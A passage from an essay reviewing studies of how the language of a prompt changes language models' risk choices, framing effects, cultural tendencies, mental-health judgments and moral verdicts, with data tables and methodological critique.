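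That is the only large shift of the four. For o1-mini in Nanjing, switching to Chinese moves the threshold from 53 to 54 percent, which changes none of the ten choices. GPT-4o's estimate for Hong Kong could hardly have risen meaningfully, because any r above about 1.36 implies taking the sure payment in all nine choices there. Switching to Chinese increased the distance from the human average in all four cases, but four small random changes would all increase it one time in sixteen.

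Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English miss cultural and linguistic cues in Chinese. The order of the options might also be responsible. The safer lottery was on the left in the Nanjing survey and on the right in the Hong Kong one. If the left-hand lottery was "Option 1" in the prompts, and the models favoured the first option more strongly in Chinese, they would look more cautious in Nanjing and less cautious in Hong Kong. o1-mini's estimates moved this way. GPT-4o's large rise in Nanjing also fits, though its tiny rise in Hong Kong doesn't. Listing each option first in half of the trials, as Goli and Singh did, would show whether order was responsible.

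### Matching averages and matching differences

In English, o1-mini came closer to the human averages than GPT-4o, with an average error of 0.27 compared with GPT-4o's 0.64. But GPT-4o put the four cities in the right order, from Nanjing (least risk averse) to Hong Kong (most), while o1-mini ranked Dhaka highest and Hong Kong second lowest. So o1-mini gives a better estimate of how risk averse people in Sydney are, but GPT-4o is better for judging whether they are more risk averse than people in Dhaka. However, the lotteries also differed between cities, and GPT-4o may have got the order right by responding to those differences.

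Switching to Chinese also had mixed results. The real gap in r between Hong Kong and Nanjing was 0.635. GPT-4o's averages for both cities were less accurate in Chinese than in English, but the gap between them fell from 1.263 to 0.703, closer to the real one. For o1-mini, the gap shrank from 0.280 to 0.140, further from the real one.

These figures don't show whether the models reproduce a human language effect. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people in one city to English or Chinese, then see whether a model shifts by the same amount when the prompt's language changes. Because this test compares only the size of the shift, a model could pass it while being far too cautious in both languages, or fail it despite being accurate in Chinese.

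A larger study of differences between countries also suggests that prompting a model in a person's native language is a poor way to imitate them. In *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) had GPT-3.5 imitate 7,286 people from 15 countries who had read a gloomy news story about the economy, some versions of which blamed politicians, immigrants or both. They checked whether GPT-3.5 placed each country on the correct side of the international average for how far the story persuaded people and moved them to act. With English prompts, it did so 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, and 70 percent of the time when the prompt also named the person's country. When the prompt named the country but was written in the person's native language, the result was not reliably better than chance.

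Bad translation is an unlikely cause, because native speakers had checked every prompt. Kwok and colleagues also assigned the languages to countries at random, so that all the simulated Greeks might answer in Dutch, and the results were about as poor as with the right languages. Mixing the languages among individuals within each country did little harm. Each language apparently shifted the answers in a way unrelated to how the country's people differ from others. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, report that civic and moral judgments also varied with the language but did not preserve the differences between countries.

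### The price of an hour's wait

The largest shifts between languages appear in *Cash or Comfort?*, which tested six models as personal assistants. In the test scenario, a user who has just arrived at an appointment can get some money back by waiting another 60 minutes, and the assistant must accept or decline for them. The researchers offered 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, five times each, and calculated the amount at which a model would accept half the time.

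| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

The price was higher than in English in 16 of the 18 comparisons, all except GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese. The researchers describe increases of up to two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), but Llama's price in Chinese is more than 1,000 times its price in English.

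Local incomes and living costs, which a model might infer from the language, don't account for these shifts. People in China earn less on average than people in Britain or the United States, so prices should have fallen in Chinese, but they rose in four of the six models. Dutch nearly tripled Claude's price, but incomes in the Netherlands are far less than three times those in English-speaking countries. Living costs should affect the models in roughly the same way, but French raised Llama's price far more than Dutch did, while Dutch raised Claude's price more than French did.

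Some of the shifts are no larger than those the researchers produced by changing the English prompt. They tried seven variations, such as writing in the first person, mentioning the user's gender, making the appointment one with a lawyer, or asking the model to reason first. Gemini's price then ranged from under €0.10 to €1.19, and Mixtral's from €0.55 to €31.98. Eight of the 18 prices in other languages fall inside the same model's English range, including all of Gemini's and DeepSeek's. The other ten fall outside it and are harder to dismiss. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in English, so its refusal of almost €1,000 in Chinese is very unlikely to be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing.

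### Uneven ability as an explanation

Language changes people's choices much less than it changes the models'. Keysar's Korean students accepted 10 percentage points more bets in English than in Korean, while GPT-4o, simulating a typical Nanjing respondent, chose the riskier lottery 20 points less often in Chinese than in English. If English counts as the model's native language, this shift is also in the opposite direction from the human one, because people on average become less averse to risk in a foreign language. No effect in the human research is as large as the change in Llama's price for an hour in a waiting room, which goes from under €1 to over €1,000 depending on the language. Llama seems unlikely to have learned the higher price from Chinese writers, since it is more than most people earn in a week.

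A more likely explanation is that the models are less able, or less well calibrated, in languages other than English. If so, the shifts should be largest in each model's weakest languages. Mixtral fits this well. Its developer, Mistral, advertised its fluency in French but not in Dutch or Chinese, the two languages in which it turned down everything under €1,000. Llama fits less well. Meta lists French but not Dutch or Chinese among its supported languages, yet the price rose sixfold in French and less than twofold in Dutch. DeepSeek's largest shift was in Chinese, although its developer is a Chinese company.

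More capable models should also vary less between languages, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o and Claude varied less than Llama and Mixtral. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the newer models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 varied more between languages than smaller models when asked how good topics such as religion or abortion are for society. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 expressed more stigma about mental illness in Chinese than in English, although both languages are plentiful in training data. The paper suggests that models may absorb different attitudes from text in each language. Neither result concerns money or risk, but both make it doubtful that language differences will disappear as models improve.

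A model that didn't understand the question might answer at random, but then it would accept about half of all offers, whatever the amount, rather than refuse nearly all of them. Random answers can't explain GPT-4o's result in Nanjing either. A model answering at random would choose the safer lottery in five of ten choices. GPT-4o already did that in English, but in Chinese it chose the safer lottery in seven.

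These models were leaning towards a particular answer, such as "no" or the safer option, which a model can do even when it understands the question perfectly. Even in English, most of the six assistants sometimes refused money that came with no wait, and when asked why, they often called such offers suspicious. If Llama is more suspicious in Chinese, it would turn down €1,000 for the same reason. It might have learned that suspicion from Chinese warnings about scams, in which case its poor calibration would come from what people write. Poor calibration is a good explanation for the extreme prices, but it doesn't rule out inherited attitudes, and for the smaller shifts the evidence can't separate the two.

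### Gains and losses in English and French

A direct test of the foreign language effect would give a model the same gain and loss problems in several languages. The closest published attempt is Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which used new scenarios so that models could not have seen them in training. It presented one of these, a border dispute, in both English and French. The model could negotiate for a certain 0.5 points, match the opponent's move for a 50 percent chance of 1 point, or escalate for a 25 percent chance of 2 points. One version described the points as gains and the other as losses prevented.

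Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 and subtracted the average score for gains from the average for losses. A positive number means the model took more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as people usually do. Each model answered each version 25 times.

| Model | Framing effect, English | Framing effect, French |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 0.56 | 0.45 |
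| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.24 | −0.16 |

The framing effect was smaller in French for every model. In English, the five models together chose to negotiate 68 percent of the time for gains and 25 percent for losses. In French, they did so 40 and 25 percent of the time. The gap fell from 42 points to 15, and nearly all of the change came from gains, as it had when Keysar's American students used Japanese. Payne did not test whether the framing effect differed between the languages, but a rough calculation from the pooled counts gives a p-value of about 0.005.

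This looks much like the human effect, but it rests on one story and one translation. The French title, *Conflit frontalier*, means "border conflict", which sounds more violent than "border dispute" and could by itself make negotiating less appealing. The framing gap also varied more between Payne's English stories than between the two languages. With the same odds and payoffs, it was 30 points in a maritime crisis and slightly reversed in a dispute over a trade route. Payne's explanation is that French terms, or the culture behind French text, make escalation seem more acceptable. To test this against a foreign language effect, a researcher could use many stories and a model trained mostly on French. If the cause is a foreign language effect, that model should show the weaker framing effect in English.

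If the result holds up, emotion need not be the cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) proposes that part of the framing effect comes from associations between words, which are stronger in a person's native language. A model would have stronger associations in the language most common in its training data. Consistent with this, GPT-4o and o3 showed no framing effect when Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols.

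Other studies that combine framing and language provide little evidence on this. Pantana, Castello and Torre (2024), in *Examining Cognitive Biases in ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 through Human Evaluation*, asked the models about two equally good hiking paths, one with a 15 percent chance of bad weather and the other with an 85 percent chance of good weather. ChatGPT 4 chose the second path every time in Italian, English and Spanish, and ChatGPT 3.5 never recognised that the paths were the same. The bias was at its maximum in every language, so the results could not show a reduction. *Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) reports a "framing effect" between Chinese and English, but uses the term for any change in risk preference after translation.

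No one seems to have published a test of whether loss aversion in models varies by language, and current models may have too little loss aversion for a foreign language to reduce. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that nine models weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, compared with about 2 times in people.

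## Cultural tendencies in Chinese and English answers

If models pick up different attitudes from Chinese and English text, the difference should appear in tests that Chinese and American people have long answered differently. Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang reported such a difference in *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Two models gave answers more typical of Chinese people when asked in Chinese and more typical of Americans when asked in English. Later studies have found this pattern in some tasks but not in others.

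### Circles, cigarettes and insurance slogans

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes the two traits the tests measured. The first is social orientation. People with an *independent* orientation, which is more common in the United States, act on their own goals and opinions, while people with an *interdependent* one, more common in China, give more weight to harmony and others' expectations. The second is cognitive style. *Analytic* thinkers rely on formal logic and explain behaviour by personality, while *holistic* thinkers pay more attention to context and explain behaviour by the situation.

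Lu, Song and Zhang tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. Dolan (2026) describes the tasks in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*. In one, the model showed how close a person is to relatives or colleagues by choosing between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. In another, it judged an argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. In a third, the model estimated how likely it was that two kindergarteners who fight would become lovers as adults.

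In Chinese, the models chose circles with more overlap than in English, rejected the cigarette argument more often and rated the romance as more likely. They also attributed people's behaviour more to the situation, and more often replied that the answer depends on the circumstances.

Language also affected which advertising slogan the models recommended for insurance. They were more likely to choose the one that began "Your family's future, your promise" over the one that began "Your future, your peace of mind" when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

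Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards don't carry over well to models. In a human study, the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, but in 100 runs of one model it measures how much the model's answers vary by chance. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, report that Lu, Song and Zhang set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. At that setting the runs barely differ, so a small change in the answer can be many standard deviations. An effect that counts as large here may therefore be smaller in practice than one that counts as small in the human research on moral dilemmas.

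The number of questions matters more than the number of runs. Sun and Wang counted only 4 to 12 items in each of the seven tasks, so an odd translation of one or two could considerably affect the results. For example, if the Chinese version of the cigarette task used a word closer to "reasonable" than to "valid", a perfectly logical model would reject the argument more often in Chinese. Lu, Song and Zhang did not release their questions, so nobody outside the team can check the wording.

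### More models and more questions

Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new questions of the same kinds for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models, four American (including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) and four Chinese. None of the experiments showed an overall effect of language. Individual models showed a significant effect in 7 of the 32 comparisons, more than the one or two expected by chance, but no model did so consistently.

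In the first experiment, models estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how likely a situation was to improve. Switching languages changed the average estimate by 0.005. Adding a sentence about how people often grow and change raised it by 0.165, about thirty times as much.

Sun and Wang concluded that the original findings were artefacts of particular models and tasks. But their own prompts may have hidden a real effect. In their published template, they told models not to assume anything unstated, such as cultural background, and to give a neutral rating when a scenario lacked detail. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they say they also told models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this one would probably shrink the difference. The first experiment was also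 a poor substitute for the original measures of social orientation, because someone can believe that a quarrel will end without putting the group first.

The closest repetition was the circle task, for which Sun and Wang had an original picture. On this task, ERNIE's answers again depended on the language, but no other model's did.

### Language crossed with the model's origin

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared American and Chinese models in English and Chinese. They used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for most tasks, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 for drawing. They ran every task 100 times with each model in each language. The table averages the scores of the American and Chinese models. Its second column shows which language should score higher if the models follow the human pattern.

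| Measure | Expected to be higher in | Chinese | English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective causes of a worker's lateness, rated 1 to 7 | Chinese | 3.05 | 2.93 | As expected (d = 0.34) |
| Individual causes of the lateness, rated 1 to 7 | English | 4.68 | 4.74 | As expected (d = 0.23) |
| Extra objects drawn in a landscape | Chinese | 10.71 | 8.91 | As expected (d = 0.49) |
| Pairing things by relationship | Chinese | 7.10 | 7.04 | No reliable difference |
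| Objects mentioned when describing a picture | Chinese | 10.06 | 10.90 | Reversed (d = 0.36) |
| Ideal frequency of excited feelings | English | 4.12 | 4.52 | As expected (d = 0.93) |
| Ideal frequency of calm feelings | Chinese | 4.72 | 4.93 | Reversed (d = 0.92) |

Americans typically want more excitement than Chinese people do, and Chinese people want more calm. The last two rows show that the models rated both as more desirable in English than in Chinese. ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum rating in all 100 English runs. A study that asked only about excitement would have misleadingly appeared to confirm that English makes models more American. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher English ratings to training that rewards models for sounding like a cheerful assistant, which seems plausible, though they did not test it.

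In the pairing task, a model had to say which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans more often pair the two animals. Averaged across the two models, language seems to have no effect, but only because their scores moved in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, and the published averages imply that GPT-4o scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. If both models' answers changed this much, Hu and colleagues can't be right to suggest that the models relate these concepts in the same way in any language.

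The country where a model was made did not predict its answers well either. GPT-4o preferred the supposedly East Asian pairs more than ERNIE did (8.10 versus 6.04). Hu and colleagues propose the term "machine culture" for such mixtures, which they say match no human culture. The term describes the results but doesn't explain them. Each task compared one American model with one Chinese model, so any difference attributed to origin could instead come from other differences between the two models.

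### Stigma and depression

Such shifts could harm people who ask models about their mental health. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* used seven standard measures of stigma. GPT-4o expressed more stigma in Chinese than in English on all seven, and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so on six. GPT-4o's largest difference, in standard deviations, was on a questionnaire about the shame of seeking help, with statements such as "It would make me feel inferior to ask a therapist for help". Its average agreement on a 5-point scale was 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, while Qwen3's was 2.41 in Chinese and 2.20 in English.

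The models then judged whether conversations about a person with psychological difficulties contained anything stigmatising. GPT-4o detected 47 percent of the stigmatising conversations in English and 43 percent in Chinese, while Qwen3 detected 55 and 44 percent. The models also rated the severity of depression in social media posts. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. The figures for Qwen3 were 46 and 17.

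The questionnaires and the decisions were separate tests, so they don't show that a model's more stigmatising attitudes caused it to overlook stigma in others, though such a link would be plausible. The paper's explanation for the first task is that models apply a stricter standard in Chinese before calling something stigmatising. That should also produce fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that Qwen3 raised slightly fewer in Chinese but GPT-4o raised slightly more, which would fit poorer understanding of the machine-translated conversations. In the second task, both models were right less than 45 percent of the time in either language. They tended to overrate mild cases, but less so in Chinese, so the lower ratings in Chinese were not always less accurate.

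In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) varied the language of the prompt separately from the culture it mentioned. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who could not concentrate and had no energy. The prompt, written in either Chinese or English, told the models to answer as someone who grew up in either China or the United States. The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recommend a therapist.

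ChatGPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the country made no reliable difference. The table shows DeepSeek's averages, calculated from the published figures.

| Where the model's character grew up | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73 | 56 |
| China | 67 | 36 |

Language mattered more than the stated culture, and the two were not interchangeable. When DeepSeek played a Chinese character, it was far more likely to recommend a therapist in English than in Chinese. ChatGPT-4o's ratings of the friend's depression were higher in English than in Chinese, but lower for an American character than for a Chinese one.

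These results come from one message and one translation. In the Chinese version, the friend has no *lìqi*, a word that usually refers to physical strength, so the friend may sound tired rather than depressed. Two bilinguals approved the translation, but DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, compared with about 63 in English. Because the 200 Chinese answers to the same sentence were identical, they provide little more information than a single answer would.

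Jia and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read about them in English. The models' answers shifted in the same direction, but the human result could come from either a cultural cue or the foreign language effect.

### Telling a model who to be

Lu, Song and Zhang also gave the models English questions with the added sentence "You are an average person born and living in China". According to Dolan, the answers closely resembled those the models gave in Chinese. Zhang and Lu suggest that users add such cues when they want advice to suit a particular culture.

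Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether telling a model to respond as a native speaker of a language can replace prompting it in that language. They took 600 questions about friends, family, relationships and work from an English-language advice forum and translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each translated question in the language of the translation. They also answered the original question in English, with an instruction to respond as a native speaker of the other language.

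In a separate test, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and redirecting the conflict, for example through a mediator or a compromise.

| Method | Confront | Withdraw | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no assigned identity | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| English, as a native speaker of another language | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |

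The assigned identity moved the rate of confrontation only about a third of the way from the English rate to the rate for the other languages. It preserved some differences between languages, since those with more confrontation under one method often had more under the other. In written advice, models with an assigned identity used more friendly words but gave less help with planning what to say. When Won and Hu left out the less accurate translations, the differences in choices kept the same direction in all 12 languages. Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results.

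These results don't quite contradict Lu, Song and Zhang's. Lu, Song and Zhang's instruction specified a person living in China, whereas a native speaker of Chinese answering in English may live in Toronto. The foreign language effect also suggests that real Chinese speakers would answer somewhat differently in English than in Chinese. Won and Hu did not collect answers from native speakers, so it is unknown which method comes closer to the advice those speakers would give.

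Other studies also suggest that identity and language have different effects. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, told eight models to answer a survey of cultural values as people from various countries would. Seven models' answers moved closer to those of the country named, but the models had trouble with China and Japan. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave a model Saudi and American identities in Arabic and English. Its answers differed less between the two identities in Arabic, mainly because of the language of the survey questions rather than the language used to describe the person. A researcher who simulates Chinese respondents in English therefore can't assume the answers would be the same in Chinese.

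### Culture and grammar as rival explanations

None of these studies isolates the effect of grammar. Switching from English to Chinese also changes the vocabulary, the script and the text the model's answer draws on. As with GPT-4's patient choices in weak-FTR languages, the cause may be the views of the people who write in a language rather than its grammar. For example, Chinese writers may say more about duties to parents and less about therapy than English writers. The same problem arises when a model's moral verdicts differ between Chinese and English.

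The studies don't name a grammatical feature that could explain the differences between Chinese and English answers. One candidate is that English sentences normally need a subject, while Mandarin speakers can leave out "I" when the context makes it clear. Perhaps constantly saying "I" draws attention to the self. Without a specific claim like this, the results aren't evidence for or against an effect of grammar.

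Lu, Song and Zhang found that a Chinese identity produced a similar shift even when the language remained English, which favours a cultural explanation over a grammatical one. Cultural associations can therefore produce such a shift, but the result does not show that they cause the one that occurs in Chinese. The associations may also come from outsiders. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), three models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than surveys of Japanese people would justify. The models may have learned a stereotype of Japan instead of the views of people who live there.

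The same study included the user's country in the question and varied only the language. Using the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly more group-oriented and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each on a 5-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable change. The effects are too small to be certain of, and they narrowly miss statistical significance after correction for testing three models. If they are real, grammar alone can't explain why they go in opposite directions, since it was the same for both models. The culture reflected in the training text can't explain this either, unless the two companies used very different text. Differences in how the companies later trained their models to give advice are a likelier cause.

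Some differences between Chinese and English answers may come from translation rather than culture or grammar. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* found that models favoured humans over AI on emotional perceptiveness in English but not in Chinese. A translation check showed that the Chinese phrase meant being considerate of others rather than sensitive to their emotions, so the models may have answered a different question in Chinese.

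Comparing cultures that share a language would keep the grammar nearly constant. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) uses part of this design, comparing models' answers in Portuguese with surveys from both Portugal and Brazil. The prompts deliberately did not specify a country, to see which population a model resembles by default. To separate culture from grammar, a researcher would also have to vary which country the prompts suggest.

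Written Mandarin makes it possible to test for cultural effects while keeping grammar constant. People in mainland China use simplified characters and people in Taiwan use traditional ones, but a question can have the same words in the same order in both scripts. A researcher could ask a model some questions on which surveys find that the two populations differ, and others on which they agree. If the model's answers differed between scripts only on the first set, and in the same direction as the surveys, the cause would have to be something the model had learned about the two societies, because the grammar would be identical. The second set is needed because models also split text in the two scripts into different tokens, which could affect any answer. If the answers did not differ on either set, the test would be inconclusive, since the model might treat both scripts as the same source.

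The opposite comparison would keep the writers the same and change the grammar. A researcher could train one small model on a collection of English text and another on a Chinese translation of it, then give both the insurance slogans. If the Chinese model still chose the slogan about the family, the views of Chinese writers could not be the reason, because its training text would contain only the views of English writers. The possible causes would then be the grammar, the vocabulary and the translation. If it chose the slogan about the individual as often as the English model did, Chinese grammar probably did not cause the shift in GPT-4's and ERNIE's answers.

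## Moral verdicts when a model reads in one language and reasons in another

A model that reads a question in Chinese tends to reason in Chinese too, so either the input language or the reasoning language could explain any difference from its answer in English. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by having models reason in Chinese about English stories and in English about Chinese ones. On average, the reasoning language had about twice as much effect as the input language on how harshly the models judged people, but the input language changed at least as many individual verdicts.

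### Four combinations of languages

Li and colleagues collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote another 1,048 from a Chinese set of moral questions as similar first-person posts. Language models translated each set into the other language. The tested models then judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly.

The study tested thirteen models, nine of them in all four combinations of input and reasoning language. Of the other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick produce no separate reasoning. With everything in English, the thirteen models blamed 39.6 percent of the Reddit narrators on average, while Reddit users had blamed 53.6 percent.

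Call the percentage of narrators a model blames its blame rate, and write it as Y(input, reasoning), with E for English and C for Chinese. The two effects are then:

input effect = ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| ) / 2

reasoning effect = ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| ) / 2

Each formula averages the two changes that result from switching one language while the other stays the same. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each change counts, not its direction. The table shows the blame rates of Ernie 4.5, Baidu's model, on the Reddit dilemmas.

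| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the language Ernie reasoned in moved its blame rate by 21.2 points for English stories and 26.5 for Chinese ones, an average of about 24 points. Changing the language of the stories moved it by less than 3 points on average.

Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, the reasoning effect averaged 7.16 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.88 on the Chinese ones, while the input effect averaged 3.46 and 3.34. The exact sizes are uncertain because the blame rates published for each model give different averages, with reasoning and input effects of 11.3 and 7.2 points on Reddit and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese set. Grok 4's Reddit rates can't be right, since they move by about 19 points although only 12 percent of its verdicts changed. Still,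 the reasoning effect is larger in both sets of figures. It was also larger (7.79 points against 3.35) when Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit test on eight models with Google's translations, so the choice of translator is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Changes that cancel out

The results look different when measured by flip rate, which is the share of items on which a model's verdict changes when only the language changes. The table compares the average effects with the mean of the nine models' flip rates.

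| Dilemmas | Language changed | Average effect on blame rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reasoning | 7.2 points | 17.8% |
| Reddit | Input | 3.5 points | 18.3% |
| Chinese | Reasoning | 6.9 points | 13.1% |
| Chinese | Input | 3.3 points | 16.1% |

The blame rate changes less than the share of verdicts that flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts in which only the reasoning language differed. Switching from English to Chinese reasoning changed 13.1 percent of verdicts from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 6.2 percent the other way. In total, 19.3 percent flipped, but the blame rate fell by only 6.9 points. When the input language changes instead, the flips cancel almost completely. On the Chinese dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 17 percent of its verdicts when the story's language changed, but its blame rate moved by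 only about one point, so roughly 9 percent of its verdicts must have flipped in one direction and 8 percent in the other.

A regression in the paper's appendix that accounts for direction confirms this. Reasoning in Chinese made verdicts more lenient on both sets of dilemmas, while the input language did not reliably make them harsher or more lenient. Li and colleagues attribute the second result to differences between models, and some models did move in opposite directions. On the Reddit dilemmas, presenting the stories in Chinese made Magistral, from the French company Mistral, about 4 points harsher and OpenAI's GPT-OSS about 6 points more lenient. But on the Chinese dilemmas, most of the shifts that cancelled out were within the same model.

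The right measure depends on the question. The average is useful for finding out whether models are more forgiving in Chinese. But a woman who asks a model whether she wronged her sister cares about one verdict, and switching the language she writes in is about as likely to change it as switching the language the model reasons in.

Many of the flips may have little to do with language. Changing both languages at once flipped 21 percent of verdicts on Reddit and 18 percent on the Chinese set, hardly more than changing one. This suggests that the same borderline dilemmas flip no matter what changes. Li and colleagues did not report how many verdicts flip when a story is reworded in English. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested rewording on two versions of Llama 3 and found that two paraphrases of the same dilemma in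 the same language received different answers about 19 percent of the time. The models and dilemmas were different, but the comparison suggests that translating a story may flip no more verdicts than rewording it. Sensitivity to wording would not, however, explain why two-thirds of the flips under Chinese reasoning were towards leniency.

### Moral priorities

Li and colleagues had five language models score each story on considerations such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. They then estimated how strongly each consideration predicted a model's verdicts in each combination of languages. The order of importance barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The main change was in how readily a model blamed people, whatever the story was about. The researchers concluded that models keep the same priorities in Chinese but apply them more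 leniently.

This conclusion is about averages, and the scores predict individual verdicts only moderately well. Some of the models' explanations do appeal to different values in different languages. In one Reddit story, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her because of medical debts, to stop showering together. In English, the verdict was that she had imposed a needless rule on guests under great stress, while in Chinese it was that homeowners may set rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in a Chinese family. Li and colleagues selected such cases because both the verdict and the values changed, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

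### Persona, compliance and length

The instruction to reason in Chinese began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", so it gave the model an identity as well as a language. An assigned identity can change a model's advice even in English. In a small test with three models and 30 stories, Li and colleagues instead told each model to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards it would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from those in English fell from 50 to 37 percent for Ernie, from 29 to 25 percent for Qwen and from 12 to 8 percent for Claude. The researchers took the remaining differences as evidence that persona is not the whole explanation. But the drops for Qwen and Claude amount to one story each, and a model may not be able to follow such an instruction.

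The compliance figures are stronger evidence that the persona matters. Models almost always reasoned in Chinese when told to, but some didn't reason in English about the Chinese dilemmas when told to. Ernie never did. It reasoned in Chinese under both instructions, but blamed 43.6 percent of narrators when the prompt called it a native English speaker and 31.5 percent when the prompt called it a native Chinese speaker. The language of its reasoning can't explain that gap, but the persona could.

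Ernie also had the largest reasoning effect in the study. In the six models that complied more than 90 percent of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to set the language a model thinks in without giving it a persona. The researchers translated the phrase "Okay, the user is asking" into the target language and inserted it at the start of the model's thinking. The model then continued in that language.

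Another possible explanation is that the models deliberated less in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to follow shorter reasoning. However, a Chinese translation usually needs only about 30 percent as many characters as the English original, so the Chinese reasoning may have had nearly as much content.

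Differences in what the models wrote also explain only part of the effect. In the quarter of pairs whose English and Chinese reasoning was most alike, 14.5 percent of verdicts still flipped, compared with 19.3 percent overall. The rate fell to 2.9 percent in pairs whose final explanations were also very similar, but this drop explains little, because a model writes its explanation to justify its verdict, and opposite verdicts naturally come with different explanations.

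### Is Chinese a foreign language to the models?

Li and colleagues compare this leniency with the foreign language effect in people. If reasoning in a weaker language causes the leniency, models whose stronger language is Chinese should be more lenient when they reason in English. The table shows how each model's blame rate changed when it reasoned in Chinese instead of English, averaged over both input languages. Negative numbers mean the model was more lenient when it reasoned in Chinese.

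| Model | Developer's country | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | China | −23.9 | −14.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | −9.7 | −3.6 |
| Qwen | China | −8.6 | −3.4 |
| GLM | China | +2.2 | −7.2 |
| Magistral | France | −12.2 | −4.6 |
| Nemotron | United States | −3.6 | +8.5 |
| Claude | United States | −0.7 | −3.6 |
| Grok | United States | −0.2 | −5.6 |
| GPT-OSS | United States | +1.9 | −5.4 |

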